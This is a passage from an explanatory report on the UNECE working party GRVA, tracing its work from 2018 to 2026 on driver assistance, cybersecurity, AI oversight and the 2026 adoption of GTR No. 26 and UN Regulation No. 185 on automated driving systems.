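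The introduction to No. 171 also acknowledges the danger that probably worried the steering group, which is that the better a system works, the more its driver may trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. Cameras can detect when a driver looks away but cannot directly detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about something else. The Regulation therefore requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, and its introduction advises them not to advertise with terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

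Governments have continued to revise the conditions in UN Regulation No. 171. By January 2026 it had a 01 series of amendments, and GRVA was considering a 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The boundary between assistance and automation now depends on who is responsible for the driving, and monitoring for hands on the wheel is one way to check that the driver is still taking part.

### Blind spots, lamps and data

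Regulation No. 151, on blind-spot detection, belongs to GRSG, the working party on general safety, but GRVA has considered an update that would add braking when the system detects a road user in the blind spot. GRVA's September 2026 agenda describes No. 151 as "currently" GRSG's responsibility and lists the proposal for further discussion. A system that only warns the driver fits GRSG's work on visibility, but one that also brakes uses technology that GRVA regulates. The two groups will have to cooperate or transfer responsibility for the Regulation.

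The original division of work has held for lighting, where the lighting working party, GRE, can write rules without judging how well the car drives. In 2018 GTB told GRVA that it wanted GRE to handle lamps for automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a GRE task force has since presented a first draft of a Regulation on marker lamps that show other road users when an automated driving system is active. The draft would require lamps at the front and rear and make them optional at the sides, in a colour defined by an SAE standard. Each country would decide whether vehicles may use the signal, and the lamps would come on automatically only in countries that require them.

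Vehicle connectivity is the least settled part of GRVA's mandate. GRVA has a standing agenda item on vehicle communications, but the task force on the subject is part of the ITS group, which reports to WP.29. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan jointly chair the task force, and China provides the vice-chair. In November 2026 the task force was planning a meeting on how to make communications available to support vehicle control systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA receives the task force's results and discusses network coverage, delays and interference. If a vehicle depended on a radio link for steering or braking, GRVA would have to be involved more directly.

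Data protection is also on GRVA's agenda, although national and regional laws decide most of it. Regulation No. 155 does not override those laws on privacy and access to vehicle data, but it requires manufacturers to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, especially over consent, when they search vehicle data for signs of attack. GRVA can therefore regulate how a manufacturer secures a car's data without deciding who may see it.

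### Artificial intelligence

GRVA was discussing artificial intelligence well before WP.29 had a group for it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*, by its session in September and October 2021 GRVA had collected statements from delegations, and the secretariat had drafted guidance and suggested committees that might continue the work.

In November 2024 the United Kingdom asked WP.29 to set up a separate group. The UK representative named six Regulations (Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 131, 152 and 171) that require a functional safety assessment, which examines whether a system could become dangerous if it malfunctions. UNECE had no framework for assessing AI within such systems, so authorities had no common way to judge whether a manufacturer had followed suitable processes. All six Regulations belong to GRVA, which would have been a reason to give it the work.

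But AI can affect the work of every working party. Germany wanted a dedicated group for transparency and visibility, and Sweden wanted all the working parties to remain free to deal with AI themselves. The United States would not support a new group without a specific list of objectives and considered a full UN framework premature. OICA opposed adding requirements on top of general AI laws. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) records the debate, which ended without a decision.

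WP.29 created the AI informal group in March 2025, this time with American support, and placed it directly under itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026). The terms of reference followed in June, and the co-chairs came from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2025). When the American co-chair briefed GRVA in January 2026, it thanked the group for a "voluntary report", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). The group has no duty to report to GRVA, although GRVA's Regulations prompted its creation.

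Its task is to produce a reference document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the August 2026 draft lists risks in specifying, training, testing and operating AI, and describes ways to manage them, with examples from perception, planning and motion control. WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by a year so that it can submit the document in June 2027. Sweden's representative has pointed out that approval authorities will eventually need to know how to assess the use of AI. If governments want binding requirements for AI in brakes, steering or driver assistance, they will have to amend the Regulations that GRVA drafts.

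## How the working groups and priorities changed from 2018 to 2026

### From forty items to a table of tasks

By its first session, in September 2018, GRVA had received about 40 items from governments, in no particular order. The chair proposed sorting them into streams, such as data management, sensors, functional requirements (what a system must be able to do) and new assessment procedures. But the experts disagreed about what should come first, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The public transport association UITP wanted GRVA to start with the safety of shared automated fleets. The expert from ITU asked for a stream on communication, including platooning, in which lorries drive in close convoys. CLEPA wanted GRVA to finish its work on automated steering, and OICA thought the work already under way covered the industry's priorities.

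GRVA discussed a framework document for automated vehicles at its second session, in early 2019. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Functional Requirements for Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), some experts had in mind a set of principles compiled from existing guidelines, while others also wanted a plan to direct future work. The version that WP.29 adopted in June 2019 included both principles, on subjects such as system safety, safe responses to failures, validation and cybersecurity, and a table that assigned tasks to groups and set deadlines.

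The table caused more argument than the principles. Germany considered the deadlines ambitious and proposed later ones. The European Commission suggested working in phases, for example motorways first, then cities, then the roads between them. OICA wanted to organise the work by use case, and warned that the work on lane keeping put passenger cars ahead of heavy vehicles, which the industry would not accept in the long run. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA decided to base the terms of reference for its new groups on the table. A government that wanted different priorities would then have to seek a change to the table. WP.29 revised it in 2021 and 2024.

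### What each group had to produce

Four informal groups took on most of the work. The group on functional requirements for automated and autonomous vehicles (FRAV) had to define what an automated vehicle must be able to do. It held a short preparatory meeting in September 2019 and agreed not to limit itself to particular speeds or types of vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Terms of Reference for the FRAV informal group* (2019). Its scope was much wider than that of Regulation No. 157, which initially covered slow motorway traffic.

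The group on validation methods for automated driving (VMAD) had to work out how to prove that a vehicle meets such requirements. It took over an ITS/AD task force with one subgroup for physical tests and audits and another for test drives in real traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD) reports to GRVA*. When Sweden's expert stressed that vehicles must perform well in use, not only when new, the Dutch expert pointed to VMAD's work on real-world data.

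The EDR/DSSAD group dealt with two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR) saves technical data from the moments around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs events such as activation of the automated driving system, which helps establish whether the human or the machine was driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, by 2026 the group had produced UN Regulation No. 160 on crash recorders, No. 169 on crash recorders for heavy vehicles, and the data storage requirements in No. 157.

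The fourth group, CS/OTA, was the task force on cybersecurity and over-the-air updates that had started under ITS/AD. In March 2019, WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and its drafts led to UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156.

Manufacturers were uneasy about VMAD. In early June 2019 the American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC), which represents US carmakers, asked GRVA to clarify the scope of the work on functional requirements and on validation. Later that month CLEPA presented two papers to WP.29, for itself and OICA, raising concerns about VMAD's draft terms of reference. WP.29 adopted the terms for all three new groups at the same session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Validation Methods for Automated Driving* (2019). The session report does not give the industry's reasons, but VMAD's choices would largely determine what manufacturers had to test, document and show to an authority.

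### From guidelines to a single drafting group

By March 2022 FRAV and VMAD had each drafted guidelines that GRVA's chair considered suitable for both treaties. The European Commission fully supported the guidelines and had already drawn on their concepts for EU legislation. The United States said FRAV's text was "not mature enough" and recommended against issuing it as an official document for the next session. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), which excerpts the debate, records no American objection to VMAD's text. OICA said it would welcome proposals for regulations based on the guidelines.

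Guidelines were easier to agree on than rules, but they would not have given manufacturers an approval that other countries had to accept. In March 2024 WP.29 amended the framework document's table to show that a single informal group on automated driving systems (ADS) would now draft binding rules.

The group had six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, China and the United States belong only to the 1998 Agreement, while the other three represent parties to both treaties, so parties to the 1958 Agreement did not have a majority. The secretaries came from industry and engineering bodies, namely AAPC, OICA, the Japanese standards centre JASIC and SAE International.

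The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in about two years. In January 2026 GRVA approved a draft GTR and a draft UN Regulation, with some wording still in square brackets. Australia, which is unusual because it is a party to the 1958 Agreement but does not issue type approvals, welcomed the recognition of its position, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

GRVA made its last corrections in May, when its experts noticed that the ADS group had left out the agreed content of one working paper. They also considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". The draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. GRVA left the question for the ADS group's July meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs'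 *ADS* (2026).

### The votes of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 AC.3 established GTR No. 26 on automated driving systems by consensus. Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for it. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, so they have no duty to consider adopting it into their own law. The United States had refused to agree to GRVA's creation in 2018, but it now thanked GRVA's chair for his leadership.

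AC.1 adopted the parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives the expected entry into force as about a month away, but that does not fit the procedure for a UN Regulation. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties six months to object. If the 1958 Agreement still has 62 parties, 13 objections would stop the Regulation. With fewer objections, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

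In the United States the next steps are less certain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, had asked for public comments on the draft GTR in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). On 31 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a separate year-long consultation on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. Manufacturers can ignore voluntary guidance, so the GTR will bind them in the United States only if NHTSA turns it into a federal rule.

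In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, said the GTR breaks a "deadlock" after a decade of failed predictions. He called it a framework "to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles", which it does under vehicle rules but not under national traffic law.

### How the ADS rules work

The rules apply to systems at SAE Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. Japan's co-chair told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, argues that its system is safe and monitors vehicles in use. A fixed set of tests could cover only a small part of what happens on open roads, and a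 manufacturer could tune its system to pass them.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning processes for finding and controlling risks from the vehicle's development to the end of its life. An auditor checks these processes, much as Regulation No. 155 requires for cybersecurity.

It then tests the driving system in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. Simulation can reproduce rare or dangerous situations many times, but its results are only as accurate as the model, so the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. Track tests use real vehicles under controlled conditions, and public road tests expose the system to unplanned situations.

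The manufacturer compiles the results into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can perform the whole driving task safely in the conditions it is built for (its operational design domain). An assessor examines the argument and may run tests to confirm it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance from the European Commission would let assessors choose virtual tests, including some outside those conditions.

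Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor how they perform and report safety-relevant events. This monitoring matters more than it does for a conventional part such as a brake lining, because the authority approved an argument about how the vehicles would behave and could test only samples of that behaviour. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

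### How good a driver?

Both sets of rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, told NHTSA that this standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". The draft GTR did not define the human baseline or specify how a manufacturer should show that its system matches it. The Alliance still supported adoption of the GTR.

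Its objection is especially strong in the United States, where the law requires objective safety standards so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles, and no authority would judge the safety case before sale.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, also asked for "demonstrable, enforceable standards" because the system takes over the driver's role. William Wallace, its director of safety advocacy, wrote that these systems "should be evaluated as drivers, not merely as vehicle features", according to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*.

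The Alliance, by contrast, asked for both clearer targets and more freedom in meeting them. It called the rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive", since some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also feared that the reporting threshold for injuries would include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. After the vote in June, OICA and CLEPA similarly praised the safety-case approach for leaving room for innovation.

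A regulation can in principle set clear targets and leave the choice of methods open. But the Alliance conceded that a measurable benchmark for human driving is still "an active area of research". If governments relaxed the rules on process before that benchmark exists, they would weaken some of the most concrete requirements in the text.

The Alliance also objected to the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which it considered unachievable. Its example of a pedestrian who steps out closer than the car's stopping distance is weak, because the car may hit the pedestrian without having caused the collision. A blocked sensor is a stronger example, because it could lead the car to cause a crash even though the manufacturer had taken reasonable precautions. The absolute wording is hard to reconcile with the GTR's general standard, the absence of unreasonable risk.

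GRVA has responded to the vague driver standard with guidance. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking account of national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). This makes the standard usable, but two authorities could accept different explanations. Other countries that apply the Regulation would then have to recognise an approval from the more lenient authority.

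Better measurements may eventually narrow that gap. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that could reveal risky driving before it leads to a crash. The researchers used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, an estimate of how soon two vehicles would meet if they kept moving as they were, scored 0.832. The results suggest that these measures could help with monitoring, but do not establish how much risk a competent and careful driver would accept.

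### Older rules that assume a driver

A driverless vehicle could meet Regulation No. 185 and still fail an older Regulation written for vehicles with a driver at a steering wheel. OICA raised this problem in March 2022. The United States suggested first identifying the relevant rules and then evaluating the provisions linked to drivers. WP.29 asked every working party to screen its Regulations and GTRs by March 2023.

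Writing the amendments took longer. In November 2025 France's representative warned that some might miss the June 2026 target and offered the option of spreading the amendments over two sessions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). In March 2026 the expert groups had 93 proposals ready or under review, and in June AC.1 adopted 92 such amendments, according to the secretariat's note on GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments also cover vehicles without traditional driver controls.

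Many of the changes are small. One proposal for Regulation No. 157 would delete a reference to foot controls and replace "override" with "deactivate". WP.29 also discussed a review of the rules for light vehicles, but the motorcycle manufacturers' association IMMA said its members made no automated vehicles in those categories and saw no urgency.

### From drafting to implementation

The effect of the new rules will depend largely on how authorities interpret them. A guidance and interpretation document will explain the requirements and give examples of suitable evidence without adding obligations. In May 2026 some countries and regions wanted to finish it early, while others feared that changing the schedule would disrupt their national consultations. The drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July. In September GRVA sent the text for discussion at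 WP.29's November session and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 will therefore probably enter into force before WP.29 adopts the guidance.

At the same September session GRVA set up a workshop where authorities, manufacturers and testing bodies can compare how they apply the rules. It first met on 15 October, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs, and its mandate runs until November 2028. GRVA's chair had suggested modelling it on earlier workshops on Regulation No. 155.

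GRVA has been more cautious about test scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations such as another car cutting in. France reported in January 2026 that the discussion had begun with a shared database but moved to a tool for exchanging information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*. Governments could use the tool to share lessons from vehicles in service and details of national traffic rules. Under the terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, the proposed task force on the exchange of scenario-relevant information could not propose scenarios for regulations, a regulatory database or any requirement to use scenarios. These limits probably made the project easier to accept, but they also mean it will not give authorities a common set of tests.

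GRVA has to fit all this into a few days of formal meetings a year. Its September 2025 session lasted four days, according to UNECE, one day less than each of its sessions in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least 43 numbered informal papers for the September session. The restructuring that UNECE's Executive Committee was discussing in November 2025 made it harder to count on more meeting time or staff. Informal groups can meet more often, but they need many of the same experts. The draft priorities for 2027 add new work on driver assistance and emergency braking to the implementation of the ADS rules, cybersecurity and software updates.

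The second phase of the ADS group, ADS2, will revise the ADS rules. It will again have six co-chairs and decide by consensus, and it is to take over work on data storage for automated driving from EDR/DSSAD. In September, the ADS group asked GRVA to send the new terms of reference to WP.29. UNECE's *Session Program* (2026) lists WP.29's next session for 17–20 November. ADS2 is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

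Several early proposals concern how a car hands control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the system to keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover is complete. The system would switch off any entertainment that it had allowed only during automated driving, and it would intensify its warnings if the person did not respond. If the person was still not ready in time, the car would have to reach a safer state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. The United Kingdom has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

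ADS2 will also discuss "end-to-end" systems, where a single AI model handles the whole driving task from perception to decisions. They can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. Japan has pointed out that it is hard to see why these systems make a decision, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. Governments and industry told Japan that Regulation No. 185 generally works for these systems and that they should not be treated as a special case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also recognised that it is important to explain decisions and find root causes, and Japan proposes to explore explainability further.
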